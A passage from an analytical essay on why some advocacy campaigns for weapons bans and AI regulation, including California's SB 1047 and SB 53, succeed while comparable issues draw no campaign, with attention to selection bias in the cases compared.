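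A domestic law has an advantage over a treaty because those it covers can't opt out. A large developer in California must comply with SB 53, whereas Russia could decline to join the Mine Ban Treaty. Developers that object have to fight a bill before it passes, as Meta and OpenAI did with SB 1047, so their resistance affects the strength of the law more than the number of companies covered. Few companies can train frontier models, and most of them are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover nearly all of them.

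### The campaigns that are missing

All seven cases attracted enough attention to leave a record. Carpenter's *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) observes that campaigners have managed to ban some weapons, but at least as many comparable ones have drawn no campaign. Her examples were depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, according to the abstract in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*. By 2013 autonomous weapons had a campaign. A few activists had raised the issue since 2004, Carpenter recounts in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, but other groups largely ignored them until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012.

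Depleted uranium counts against the claim about narrow objects. It is a single metal, which makes it easier to define than almost any weapon in the table. Duck of Minerva reported that a network of organisations has lobbied against it and that Iraq has called for a ban, but no treaty prohibits it. Two more examples come from the preparations for the laser talks, when Sweden also proposed a protocol on naval mines and Switzerland proposed one on small-calibre bullets. Doswald-Beck writes that both received very little attention and that the ICRC decided to concentrate on lasers.

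Leaving out failures like these makes narrow demands look more successful than they are. The missing cases must include wide demands too, and nobody has counted either kind. The selection also makes the remaining cases more alike. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues, 2014) reports focus groups in which practitioners judging particular issues pointed most consistently to the nature of the issue and to relations between organisations. If large organisations mostly adopt issues that look winnable, comparing only adopted issues will understate how much those features matter.

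An opposite bias makes modest demands look less effective than they are. Campaigners often ask for less because they face strong resistance, as Senator Wiener did after the veto of SB 1047, so modest demands are disproportionately common in hard cases.

The cases are also not independent. Human Rights Watch worked on all five weapons, and Goose writes in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that the killer robots campaign took the bans on mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as its model. With twelve possible conditions for success and only seven overlapping cases, no tally can separate the effect of scope from the effects of the other conditions.

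Pairs of cases that share most of their circumstances, such as the two California bills or the mine and laser talks in Vienna, are better evidence, but even these differ in more than the scope of the demand. Newsom's advisers had recommended something like SB 53 before he signed it, and the Pentagon had already given up blinding lasers while it still wanted to keep its mines.
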